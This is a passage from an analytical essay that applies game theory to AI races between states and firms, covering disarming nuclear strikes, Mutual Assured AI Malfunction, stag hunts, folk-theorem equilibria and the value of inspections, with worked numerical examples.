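Suppose that building the system also brings A economic benefits worth 3, whether or not it attacks, and that G = 10 and L = 990. If s is 95 per cent, a strike has an expected payoff of 9.5 − 49.5 = −40, so A builds the system but doesn't attack. If s is 99.5 per cent, the expected payoff is 9.95 − 4.95 = 5, so A builds the system and attacks. A model that reduced every racing state's payoff to account for a 10 per cent chance of an attack would be wrong in both cases.

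A worse war raises this threshold, because a state can avoid war by not striking if its rival also refrains. In Tan's race to deploy AGI, by contrast, the harm from a catastrophe cancels out.

### Could AI make a disarming strike reliable?

In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to bring s anywhere near the level required. Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could devastate the enemy's cities. A nuclear state can destroy those cities even while it is losing on the battlefield. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. AI-driven economic growth would not change this. The leading state would need a way to destroy its rival's weapons before they could be launched, or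 a nearly perfect defence against them.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at nearly the same moment. Suppose there are 200 targets, and the attacker has a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. Its chance of destroying all 200 is only about 82 per cent. To raise that to 99 per cent, it could afford to miss only about one target in 20,000. (A single surviving weapon would do less damage than 200, so L would be smaller too, but one weapon can still destroy a city.)

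The attacker also has to know what s is. Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike in the real world, whereas engineers can test and correct a national air traffic system while it runs. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success for an operation with thousands of uncertain steps. A government whose advisers put s at 99.5 per cent could do little to check whether the true figure was 90 per cent.

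The defender can make the attacker's task harder still, even without its own AGI. It can deploy decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and choose its moves with a physical randomising device whose output no amount of intelligence can predict. It could hide weapons on the seabed or smuggle them into the attacker's country in advance, which would also get around a missile shield. A cyberattack on the defender's communications would probably disrupt them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to follow it with a physical attack.

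Fearon makes an exception for AGI that could control the minds of a rival's leaders, because these measures would be useless against it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think it is futile to set limits on what superintelligence could do. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, they compare people who speculate about whether it could disarm a nuclear state to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason for humility about inventions nobody has thought of, but it has less force against Fearon's argument about information, because a more intelligent attacker would still lack data from real tests.

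Smaller attacks are easier to justify because they risk less. They may also be deniable, so that the victim can retaliate only if it can identify the attacker. If the victim identifies the attacker with probability a, and then retaliates whether or not the attack worked, the attack is worthwhile when sG exceeds aL. With G = 1 and L = 5, an attack that was certain to be traced would never be worthwhile, but one with a 5 per cent chance of being traced would be worthwhile whenever s was above 25 per cent. An engineered disease might also infect the attacker's own population. If that made G negative, no value of s would justify using it.

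### Acting on a mistaken fear

An article in Lawfare presents the problem as a dilemma. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world. If AGI threatens deterrence, states will take great risks to preserve their ability to strike back. Governments have to choose before they know which is true, so their beliefs about AGI may matter more than its actual capabilities.

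Karl Mueller of RAND, who wrote another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the most likely route from an AI race to war is a preventive attack, in which a state tries to halt a rival's real or imagined progress. The volume's editors add that fear of a disarming strike could motivate such an attack even if the strike is "a technical fantasy".

Suppose B thinks there is a probability p that A will soon be able to disarm it and will do so, in which case B would lose 100. Attacking A's AI project now would mean a loss of 20 for B and would have a 60 per cent chance of stopping the project. The attack is worthwhile if 60p is greater than 20, so B attacks if p is above one third, whether or not A could really disarm it.

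Mueller describes three ways for A to avert such an attack, and each changes a different number:

- **Protection.** If stronger defences cut B's chance of stopping the project to 25 per cent, B attacks only if it puts p above 80 per cent. Defences are expensive, though, and B can look for whatever A has left unprotected.
- **Threats.** If the prospect of retaliation raises the cost of attacking from 20 to 50, B attacks only if it puts p above 83 per cent. B has to believe that A would retaliate.
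- **Reassurance.** This leaves the threshold at one third but lowers B's estimate of p. It can conflict with protection, because one way for A to reassure B is to leave its own AI facilities open to attack.

Mueller also advises a state leading the race not to exaggerate the military potential of AGI, since doing so raises its rival's estimate of p. The US government has limited control over such claims, because AI companies have an incentive to exaggerate in order to attract investment.

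Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Refraining is then worth less than 0, because the state may be struck first. Suppose that G = 1, L = 99, and a state that is struck first also loses 99. If the state thinks its rival will strike first with probability r, striking is the better choice when s, its chance of success, is above 0.99(1 − r). When r is 0, a strike with a 60 per cent chance of success is far too risky. But if the state puts r above about 39 per cent, the same strike becomes the better choice. Its rival can reason in the same way, so each side's fear can justify the other's.

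Mueller nevertheless expects states to keep deterring major wars, because such wars would clearly do so much damage. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them less likely to start a preventive war but also less careful about losing control of AI. States might abandon this restraint if they saw clear evidence that a rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States was willing to risk nuclear war to prevent a shift in the balance of power.

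### Threats that nobody would carry out

The calculation of when a strike is worthwhile assumed that B retaliates automatically after a failed strike. In reality, B would have to decide whether to retaliate, and retaliation could be hard to justify once the attack had happened. Suppose A can attack B or refrain, and B plans either to submit or to retaliate if attacked. Retaliation leads to a war that ruins both.

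| | B would submit | B would retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **A attacks** | 5, −10 | −100, −100 |

This game has two equilibria in which neither state randomises. In one, A attacks and B submits. In the other, B plans to retaliate if attacked, so A does not attack. B has no reason to change its plan in the second equilibrium, because it never has to carry it out.

But if A did attack, B would have to choose between −10 and −100, and it would submit. Nash equilibrium allows B's empty threat because it only requires that neither player would gain by changing its whole strategy, given what the other player does. It places no separate requirement on choices in situations that never arise. Subgame perfection, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, also requires the strategies to be an equilibrium in every part of the game that could be played as a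 game of its own, including the part that follows an attack. An analyst can find such an equilibrium by working backward from the end of the game. B would submit, and A can predict this, so A attacks. The equilibrium in which B's threat deters A is therefore not subgame perfect.

The fact that mutual deterrence is a Nash equilibrium therefore doesn't show that it would work. B must also want to carry out its threat after an attack, or A must think B might. B might retaliate out of anger, or because its officers were following orders they had received before the attack. Attacking is worthwhile for A only if A thinks the chance of retaliation is below 5/105, or about 4.8 per cent. Mueller likewise argues that nuclear threats in general can deter even when leaders doubt they would be carried out, because leaders take even a small chance of so much destruction seriously. But few would believe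 a threat to answer a minor cyberattack with nuclear weapons at all, so its destructiveness would not make it an effective deterrent.

### The doomsday machine

A state can also make a threat credible by giving up the choice of whether to carry it out. In 1960 Herman Kahn imagined a computer that would respond to an attack by setting off enough bombs to destroy all human life. Kahn did not recommend building this doomsday machine, but it showed where pursuing credibility above all else could lead.

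Suppose B can decide whether to build the machine before A moves. If B doesn't build it, A attacks, B submits and B gets −10. If B does, an attack would give A −100, so A refrains and B gets 0. Building the machine is therefore B's best choice, and mutual restraint is now a subgame-perfect equilibrium because B can no longer back down.

The machine deters A only if A knows about it. If B builds it in secret, A attacks as before and both states are destroyed, as in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*. Announcing the machine is not enough if A thinks B is bluffing, because A must believe that the probability that it exists and works is above the same 4.8 per cent.

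The machine can also go off by mistake. If this happens with probability f, building it is worth −100f to B, compared with −10 for leaving itself open to attack. B should therefore build it only if f is below 10 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance of a misfire each year, the cumulative chance would pass that limit in the eleventh year. If B valued the end of human life at −10,000, the limit would be 0.1 per cent, and the same machine would be too dangerous to run for even one year. If A already thought B at least 5 per cent likely to retaliate in anger, the machine would add only the danger of a misfire.

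Rendall and colleagues describe the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions. Several governments have said they will keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear state would do so, since automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. An AI system in charge of launches would make retaliation more certain, but it might miss something a person would grasp intuitively, or an adversary might manipulate it. Both problems increase f, and manipulation could also stop the system from retaliating when it should, which would undo the credibility it was meant to provide.

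### Leaving something to chance

Thomas Schelling's answer to the problem of credibility was "the threat that leaves something to chance". A state that would never deliberately start a ruinous war might still take a step that made one more likely, such as sending warships to confront an opponent's. Neither side would then fully control what happened, and the danger would put pressure on both to give way.

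How much risk a state will accept depends on what it stands to lose by giving way. Suppose A has seized something from B that is worth 5 to A and 10 to B. War is again worth −100 to each. A prefers giving way, which gives it 0, to holding on if the risk of war is above 4.8 per cent. B prefers running a risk of up to 10 per cent to accepting the loss. B can therefore raise the risk beyond A's limit without reaching its own.

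In 1988 and 1990, Robert Powell turned this idea into formal models in which a state can either back down or raise the shared risk further. A state's resolve is the highest risk it will accept in order to prevail. If states A and B both knew that A's resolve was 4.8 per cent and B's was 10 per cent, A would give way at once, or would never have started the dispute. Crises become dangerous because neither state is sure of the other's resolve. A state may raise the risk in the hope that its opponent will give way first, and the less resolute state sometimes wins.

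Fearon compares conventional conflicts to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which states bid by accepting risk. Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than the United States or China cares about removing him, so he can outbid much stronger opponents. AI could make a state stronger in a conventional conflict without giving it an advantage in a nuclear crisis. It could also increase the risk that states are willing to accept. If A and B were in a dispute over a technology worth 50 to A, and B would lose 60 if A got it, A would accept a 33 per cent risk of war and B a 60 per cent risk.

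### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang applied deterrence to AI development itself. They expected rivals to sabotage any state that bid for AI dominance, through anything from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In Root's model, states sabotage each other in equilibrium, whereas under MAIM the threat of sabotage is supposed to keep them from racing.

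Critics soon objected that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that states could retaliate reliably or tell who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that MAIM requires neither ability because it relies on preemption. A state disrupts a rival's project when it sees the project as an imminent threat, much as the United States has acted against Iran's nuclear programme.

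This gives MAIM an advantage over the threat of nuclear retaliation. Suppose a successful bid for superintelligence by A would be worth 50 to A and −60 to B, and both would get 0 if A held back. Sabotaging the project lowers B's payoff by 5, which includes the risk of escalation. If B stops the project, A loses the 10 it invested. B will want to sabotage a bid it has noticed if its chance of stopping the bid is above 5/60, or about 8 per cent. B's threat is credible without a doomsday machine because carrying it out could still prevent B's loss.

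Deterring A is much harder. A will hold back only if the overall chance that B notices the bid and stops it is above 50/60, or about 83 per cent. A 90 per cent chance of noticing the bid and a 90 per cent chance of stopping it once noticed are not quite enough, because together they give 81 per cent. If the overall chance is too low to deter A but sabotage is still worthwhile for B, then in equilibrium A races and B sabotages the bid.

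For MAIM to prevent a race, then, several things must be true:

- Each state can see its rival's progress in time to act.
- Sabotage stops a project, or sets it back far enough to matter.
- Each state knows roughly which activities would provoke its rival.
- The risk of escalation is tolerable. If sabotage carried a 10 per cent chance of a war worth −1,000 to B, the expected cost would be 100, and B would not attack even to prevent a loss of 60.

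### Seeing a rival's progress

A red line is an activity that would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja's example is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation of AI without human help. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that this red line comes too late and is too hard to detect. The recursion might be over before a rival could respond. AI systems also take over research gradually, so a state could keep advancing in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack.

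MAIM's supporters want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. A vague red line can work, but a cyberattack that blacks out a country is a distinct event that both sides would recognise, and progress towards automated research may not include such an event.

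Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), describes two kinds of mistake. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and conclude that China was seeking superintelligence. Or it might miss a real attempt because the decisive advance was a new algorithm, which satellites cannot detect. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that required much less infrastructure than its American competitors.

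The first kind of mistake could be common. If sabotage has a 50 per cent chance of working in the example above, B gains from attacking any project it considers at least 17 per cent likely to be a real bid, so most of the projects it attacks could be harmless. Such mistakes also weaken deterrence, because A gains less by holding back if it may suffer sabotage anyway. If A expected to lose 5 on average even when it held back, the chance of being stopped would have to rise from 83 to 92 per cent to deter it. AI Frontiers warns of a spiral in which each state attacks because it expects its rival to mistake its intentions and attack first.

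Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes conflict more likely, but they attribute the danger to the race to build superintelligence rather than to MAIM. They argue that states would spy on and sabotage each other even without MAIM, and that agreed inspections and a recognised scale of escalation would make this less dangerous. This is a fair defence of MAIM as a policy, but it does not establish that states will have enough information about each other for deterrence to work.

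### What a racing state has to lose

MIRI doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a determined state. Developers can restore a version of the model saved before the attack and spread their hardware over many sites. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often covertly sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued at a slower pace. This is the example's equilibrium when sabotage is worthwhile but not effective enough to deter.

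Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier AI is unusually exposed. Its data centres are too large and hot to move underground easily, many laboratories have weak security, and states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take money and time that a racing state would rather spend on research.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raise a different objection. A state loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it may as well try to finish. In the example, A lost an investment of 10 if B stopped it. If being stopped left A no worse off than holding back, A would race unless it was certain to fail.

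Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a state from racing. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would confirm its intentions and justify stronger measures. They think a state that foresaw this would not make the bid. But the deterrent then depends on stronger measures that would hurt A beyond the loss of its project. MIRI argues that these would have to include attacks on other targets, which would move MAIM closer to the threats of punishment it was supposed to avoid and increase the danger of uncontrolled escalation.

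Hendrycks and Khoja are right that sabotage can stop a project even if nobody knows who was responsible. But they also say that early, limited attacks can show a rival that it has crossed a line. An anonymous attack would be a poor warning, since the victim might not know whose line it had crossed or might mistake the sabotage for an accident. An attack that is easy to trace is a clearer warning but gives the victim someone to retaliate against.

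*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of the three members of the Rendall group, supports deterrence as a way to avoid a race. It also warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile attacks alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

### Is MAIM an equilibrium?

A LessWrong post, *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, rejects MAIM because it fails to settle into a Nash equilibrium. Taken literally, the objection is wrong, because Nash's theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium in any finite game with ordinary payoffs, but MAIM can lack a stable pair of fixed choices. Suppose sabotage works 90 per cent of the time and does A no harm if A has no secret project. If B can see what A is doing, A holds back. If B can see nothing, no pair of fixed choices is stable, because B would not bother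 to sabotage a state that was certain to hold back, and A would race if it were sure that B would not attack. In the only equilibrium, A races with a probability of about 9 per cent and B launches its sabotage with a probability of about 93 per cent, usually when A has no project to sabotage.

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, estimates a chance of about 25 per cent that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months, assuming the United States is ahead. This is the product of three estimates. China would have to expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (about 70 per cent likely), carry out sabotage effective enough to cause such a delay (60 per cent), and persuade the United States to back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent). Raising each estimate by 10 percentage points gives 39 per cent, and lowering each by 10 gives 15 per cent.

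The first of these estimates depends partly on Fearon's question about disarming strikes. If China were confident that its nuclear forces would survive, it would have less reason to fear or sabotage American superintelligence. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should make China more aware of the risks of a race to superintelligence. That suggestion is in tension with Mueller's advice not to exaggerate the power of AGI, since fear of that power might provoke an attack.

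MIRI would keep the threats but move the red lines to an earlier stage, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could observe these activities more easily and would have longer to respond, but this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI for everyone. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller also recommend resilience, along with ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons.

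Resilience weakens the deterrence that MAIM relies on. In the example above, as A's project becomes harder to stop, B first loses its power to deter A. B still has a reason to attack until its chance of success falls below about 8 per cent. A state that protected its laboratories only moderately well could therefore face both a race and a campaign of sabotage.

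## When there is more than one equilibrium

An analyst who knew every payoff might still not be able to predict whether two states would race. In a stag hunt, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria, and the definition of Nash equilibrium gives no reason to expect one over the other.

### How sure a state has to be

In the RAND model, racing improves a state's chance of being first, which adds g = (0.5 − x)(A − B) to its expected payoff whatever its rival does. Suppose a state thinks its rival will pause with probability q.

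- If the rival pauses, racing gains g but brings on the shared cost c, so pausing is better by c − g.
- If the rival races, the state has to bear c anyway, so pausing is worse by g.

Pausing is the better choice if q(c − g) is greater than (1 − q)g, which simplifies to

q > g/c.

Abraham and colleagues do not calculate this threshold, but it follows from their payoffs. With g = 1.6, as in the earlier examples, it gives:

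| Shared cost, c | The state should pause if its rival is at least this likely to pause |
|---|---|
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 16 | 10% |

All four rows are stag hunts with the same two equilibria. In the first row, a state could pause only with strong evidence that its rival was holding back. In the last, it could pause even if it thought its rival would probably race.

A state with no idea what its rival will do might treat the rival's two actions as equally likely. When c = 3, pausing is then worth 3.7 (the average of 6 and 1.4) and racing 3.8 (the average of 4.6 and 3), so racing is the safer choice. When c = 4, pausing is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so pausing is safer. The two options are worth the same at c = 2g, which is 3.2 in this example.

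### Higher payoff or lower risk

In 1988 John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a theory of how rational players would choose among equilibria, using two criteria called payoff dominance and risk dominance. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player prefers it. In a stag hunt, mutual pausing payoff-dominates mutual racing because both states prefer it. Risk dominance depends on what each player would lose if it alone left an equilibrium. A state that leaves a mutual pause loses c − g, and one that leaves a mutual race loses g. Multiplying the two states' losses gives a score for each equilibrium, and the one with the higher score is risk-dominant. When c = 3, the scores are 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96 for pausing and 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56 for racing, so racing is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, this test always gives the same result as the calculation that treats the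 rival's two actions as equally likely.

The two criteria select different equilibria when c is between 1.6 and 3.2, because mutual pausing gives both states a higher payoff but racing is safer for each. Above 3.2, both criteria select mutual pausing. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to the higher payoff, but in 1995 Harsanyi proposed a new theory that relied on risk dominance instead.

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme had given a reason for that choice in 1993. They showed that if each player sees the payoffs with a small error, and so is unsure what the other has seen, rational players in games like this one end up in the risk-dominant equilibrium. Governments that separately estimate the cost of an AI catastrophe are in a similar position, but with much larger errors. A mutual pause is therefore possible when the cost is just above 1.6, but there is much better reason to expect one when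 it is above 3.2.

### Focal points and promises

People often coordinate without any such calculation. Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The payoffs favoured neither answer, but both stood out, and each person could expect the other to notice that. Schelling called such answers focal points.

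Schelling used the idea to explain why limits in war tend to be simple. Two enemies can arrive at "no gas" without talking, whereas "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. A complete halt to large training runs would similarly be easier to settle on than RAND's "baseline" pace, which two governments could define differently. But the status quo can also be a focal point, so if both states are already racing, each may expect the other to continue.

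A public promise to pause may not create a better expectation, for a reason Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990. When c = 3, a state that intends to race gets 4.6 if its rival pauses and 3 if its rival races, so it too wants its rival to pause. It would therefore make the same promise as a state that intends to pause, and the promise reveals nothing about whether the state making it is sincere. In practice, people seem to trust such promises more than this argument implies. In laboratory stag hunts that Russell Cooper and colleagues reported in 1992, players usually reached the better equilibrium when both could announce their intentions beforehand. However, they were playing for small sums, so misplaced trust cost them little.

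### Why repetition adds equilibria

Repeating a game can make cooperation possible, but it usually makes the outcome harder to predict. Abraham and colleagues cite a 1986 version of the folk theorem by Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin, which shows that almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium in a game without a known last round. For this to hold, each player's average payoff must exceed the lowest its rivals could force on it, and the players must care enough about the future.

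In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each state gets 3 if both pause and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and a lone pauser gets 1. Racing guarantees a state at least 2, so any pattern that gives each state an average above 2 can be an equilibrium when the game is repeated. Both states could pause in every round. Or A could race in every third round while B always paused, which would give A an average of 3.33 and B 2.33. B would accept this if the alternative were a permanent race worth 2 per round. Racing in every round is also an equilibrium.

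The states' patience determines which of these patterns can last. If they punish cheating by racing permanently, the equal pause holds as long as each state values a payoff in the next round at least half as much as the same payoff now. The lopsided pause requires about 83 per cent, because B has less to lose by ending it.

The two states can therefore agree that a pause is better than a race and still disagree about which pause to have. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to encourage a mutual deal. The folk theorem does not determine which outcome the two states will reach, since a permanent American lead, an equal pause and an unlimited race could all be equilibria of the same game.

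### A race that AGI can end

The folk theorem assumes that a cheat will face many more rounds in which others can punish it. In RAND's repeated game, AGI may arrive in the round in which a state cheats, and the game is then over. Abraham and colleagues write p for the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round. In a round without AGI, each state earns C if both pause and D if both race, and a lone racer earns F. Suppose the states rely on a grim trigger, so that one violation leads to permanent racing. RAND's condition for keeping the pause can be rearranged as

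c + (C − D)p/(1 − p) > (1 − p)g + (F − D)p.

The left side is what a state loses when the pause collapses, which is the shared cost plus the difference in earnings over the rounds before AGI arrives. The right side is what the state gains in the round when it cheats. It gets a better chance of being first if AGI arrives immediately, and extra earnings if it doesn't.

With g = 1.6 and c = 1, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that C = 1 and F = 1.5.

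| Chance of AGI in each round | Earnings if both race, D | Loss from cheating | Gain from cheating | Does the pause hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.90 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 80% | 0.9 | 1.03 | 1.40 | No |
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.52 | No |

In the second row, AGI will probably arrive before the other state can respond, so the threat of future racing does little to deter cheating. A government that thinks AGI is close is therefore harder to deter than one that thinks it is decades away.

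The third row shows that a distant AGI does not always make a pause more attractive. As p approaches 1, the condition depends almost entirely on whether C is greater than D, meaning that two pausing states earn more in the meantime than two racing ones. They might earn more if haste led to costly accidents or wasteful spending. But if faster development brings better products to both countries, D is greater than C, and a long wait for AGI makes the pause less attractive. RAND's model includes no estimate of C or D.

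### When two firms can keep pace with safety

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives exact conditions for restraint in a race between firms. In September 2026, leading AI executives called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. In the model, two firms pace when they advance exactly as fast as the safety threshold, which avoids any risk of disaster.

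To illustrate the conditions with invented growth rates, suppose that developing at top speed adds 30 per cent a year to a firm's own profits and takes 20 per cent a year off its rival's. Suppose also that safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and that the risk of disaster is the same however far the firms are above the threshold.

| Risk of disaster from racing, per year | Equilibria when the firms start level at the threshold |
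|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 5% to 15% | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 15% | Pacing, but not racing in all circumstances |

The lower limit compares two racing firms with two pacing ones. Racing firms' profits grow by 10 per cent a year (30 from their own development minus 20 lost to the rival) and pacing firms' by 5, so racing together is worthwhile if the added risk is below 5 per cent. The upper limit is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone. It still loses 20 per cent a year to its racing rival, but its own development adds 15 per cent instead of 30. If racing carries a risk above 15 per cent, even a firm with a racing rival gains by slowing down for a while. Between the limits, each firm would prefer that both pace, but neither can bring that about alone, as in the stag hunt.

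These results describe strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions. If firms can also respond to past events, a grim trigger can support permanent pacing, but still only if pacing is worth at least as much as mutual racing. Below the lower limit, a firm can always do better by racing, so no threat would help. Proving that perpetual racing is then the only possible outcome requires an extra condition on how heavily the firms discount future profits. With the growth rates above, the discount rate would have to exceed 125 per cent a year, far higher than any normal firm's. At lower rates, the theorem does not rule out other patterns.

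Between the two limits, one such pattern can be an equilibrium if the firms are patient enough. They take turns at risky development, and both earn more than they would by pacing. As in the folk theorem, adding threats and rewards also adds an outcome that people outside the game would not choose, since the public would prefer that both firms pace.

The model also covers firms that keep their most advanced systems hidden until they deploy them. Such a firm could race in secret and build a lead before its rival noticed. With a discount rate of 15 per cent and a disaster risk of 6 per cent a year, pacing is an equilibrium only if the delay before deployment is at most about a year. If the risk is 10 per cent, the delay can be nearly six years. The paper suggests that firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow their internal research.

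Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China. The firms in their model consider only their own lost profits from a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took the wider losses into account, as a government presumably would. But a firm that falls behind in the model keeps earning money, so a government that feared conquest would have more reason to race than these firms do.

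### Is the superintelligence race a stag hunt?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the contest to build ASI is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. People who favour racing assume that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. The paper starts from these assumptions and argues that they imply three dangers.

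If ASI could neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. Rivals that did not understand the implications of ASI would not have this reason to attack, but there would also be no race. A state could try to hide its project, but the data centres would be too large to hide. Its rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety.

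A state can gain a decisive advantage only through a sudden jump in AI capability, because gradual improvement would give other states time to catch up or intervene. But a sudden jump also leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling the system, and a system that could defeat any army would threaten the survival of the state that lost control of it.

Whoever controlled such a system would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, so an American project meant to defend liberal democracy could end it.

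Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state would prefer not to build ASI if it believed its rival would not. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for mutual cooperation, 2 for defecting alone, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. (Their table lists the column player's payoff first. Read in the usual order, it would be a harmony game.) With these numbers, a state should cooperate if its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do so. They therefore argue that verification "could be far from perfect" and still be good enough.

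Another example in the same paper has the opposite result. The United States is close to building ASI and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build ASI if the United States holds back, and considers that outcome just as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. It would hold back only if it were at least 90 per cent sure that China would too. Including the risks of war and of concentrated power would lower this threshold. If they raised the total danger of going ahead to 30 per cent, the United States would need to be only 70 per cent sure.

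The two examples differ so much because a decisive military advantage makes racing more dangerous, which favours restraint, but also makes holding back alone disastrous. If cooperating alone were worth −8 instead of 0 in their table, the required confidence would rise from 11 to 53 per cent. Katzke and Futerman make a good case that both states would prefer a mutual pause. Their case that a pause needs only a little trust is weaker, because it depends on how the fear of catastrophe compares with the fear of defeat.

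They also suggest that two states could trust each other if each showed that it was reliably rational, since neither would then have a reason to defect. But in a stag hunt, a rational state does have a reason to defect if it expects its rival to defect. Each state would need to know both that the other was rational and what the other expected.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. That is unconditionally true only in a harmony game. In a stag hunt, it depends on what each state expects the other to do.

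Boris Babic and Brian Wong, in Fortune (2026), also compare global AI competition to a stag hunt, but they define the stag differently, as both avoiding mistakes, such as escalating because one side overestimates the other's threat, and gaining from commerce. Two governments could cooperate on all of this while still racing towards ASI. Evidence that they are in a stag hunt over crisis communication is therefore not evidence that they are in one over ASI.

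The American and Chinese leaders took a small step towards cooperation in May 2026 by agreeing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). That September, Chris McGuire, who had led American policy on AI and China in the Biden White House, still judged a deal "extremely unlikely today" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*. His pessimism is compatible with a stag hunt, in which two states can stay in the worse equilibrium indefinitely.

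### What verification can change

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes in place of trust. On this view, restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. In the stag hunt above, a state is confident enough when it believes the probability that its rival will pause is above g/c. Inspections can help it reach that threshold by providing evidence that the rival is pausing.

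Inspections can also lower the threshold. Let d be the chance that inspectors catch a violation early enough for the other state to start racing too before AGI arrives. A cheat then gains its advantage only if nobody catches it in time, so a state should pause if the chance of its rival pausing is above

(1 − d)g/c.

With g = 1.6 and c = 3, the threshold is 53 per cent without inspections. It falls to 27 per cent if inspectors catch half of all violations in time, and to 11 per cent if they catch four fifths. Inspections don't change the states' payoffs for each outcome, but they make a state that pauses less likely to end up pausing alone.

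In a prisoner's dilemma, knowing that a rival is pausing does not help sustain a pause. Inspections can support one only if they let states respond to cheating. In the earlier example with c = 1, cheating was worthwhile only if AGI was more than 62.5 per cent likely to arrive before the rival responded, so inspectors would have to catch more than 37.5 per cent of violations early enough for the rival to respond before AGI arrived.

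False alarms reduce the value of a pause, because each one can start the race the agreement was supposed to prevent. Suppose again that c = 1 and that inspectors catch half of all violations in time. Cheating is then worth 5.8, and an unbroken pause is worth 6. If false alarms turned more than one pause in five into a race, keeping the agreement would be worth less than breaking it.

Mutual racing remains an equilibrium unless inspections catch every violation in time. Inspections cannot help two governments that never start a pause because each expects the other to race. Katzke and Futerman consider political will a bigger obstacle than technology. They quote Allan Krass, who wrote about nuclear arms control that verification can only aid a process founded on a shared recognition that the race is futile and dangerous. They think verification's main role could be to establish some initial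 trust, which would grow as both states kept to the agreement.

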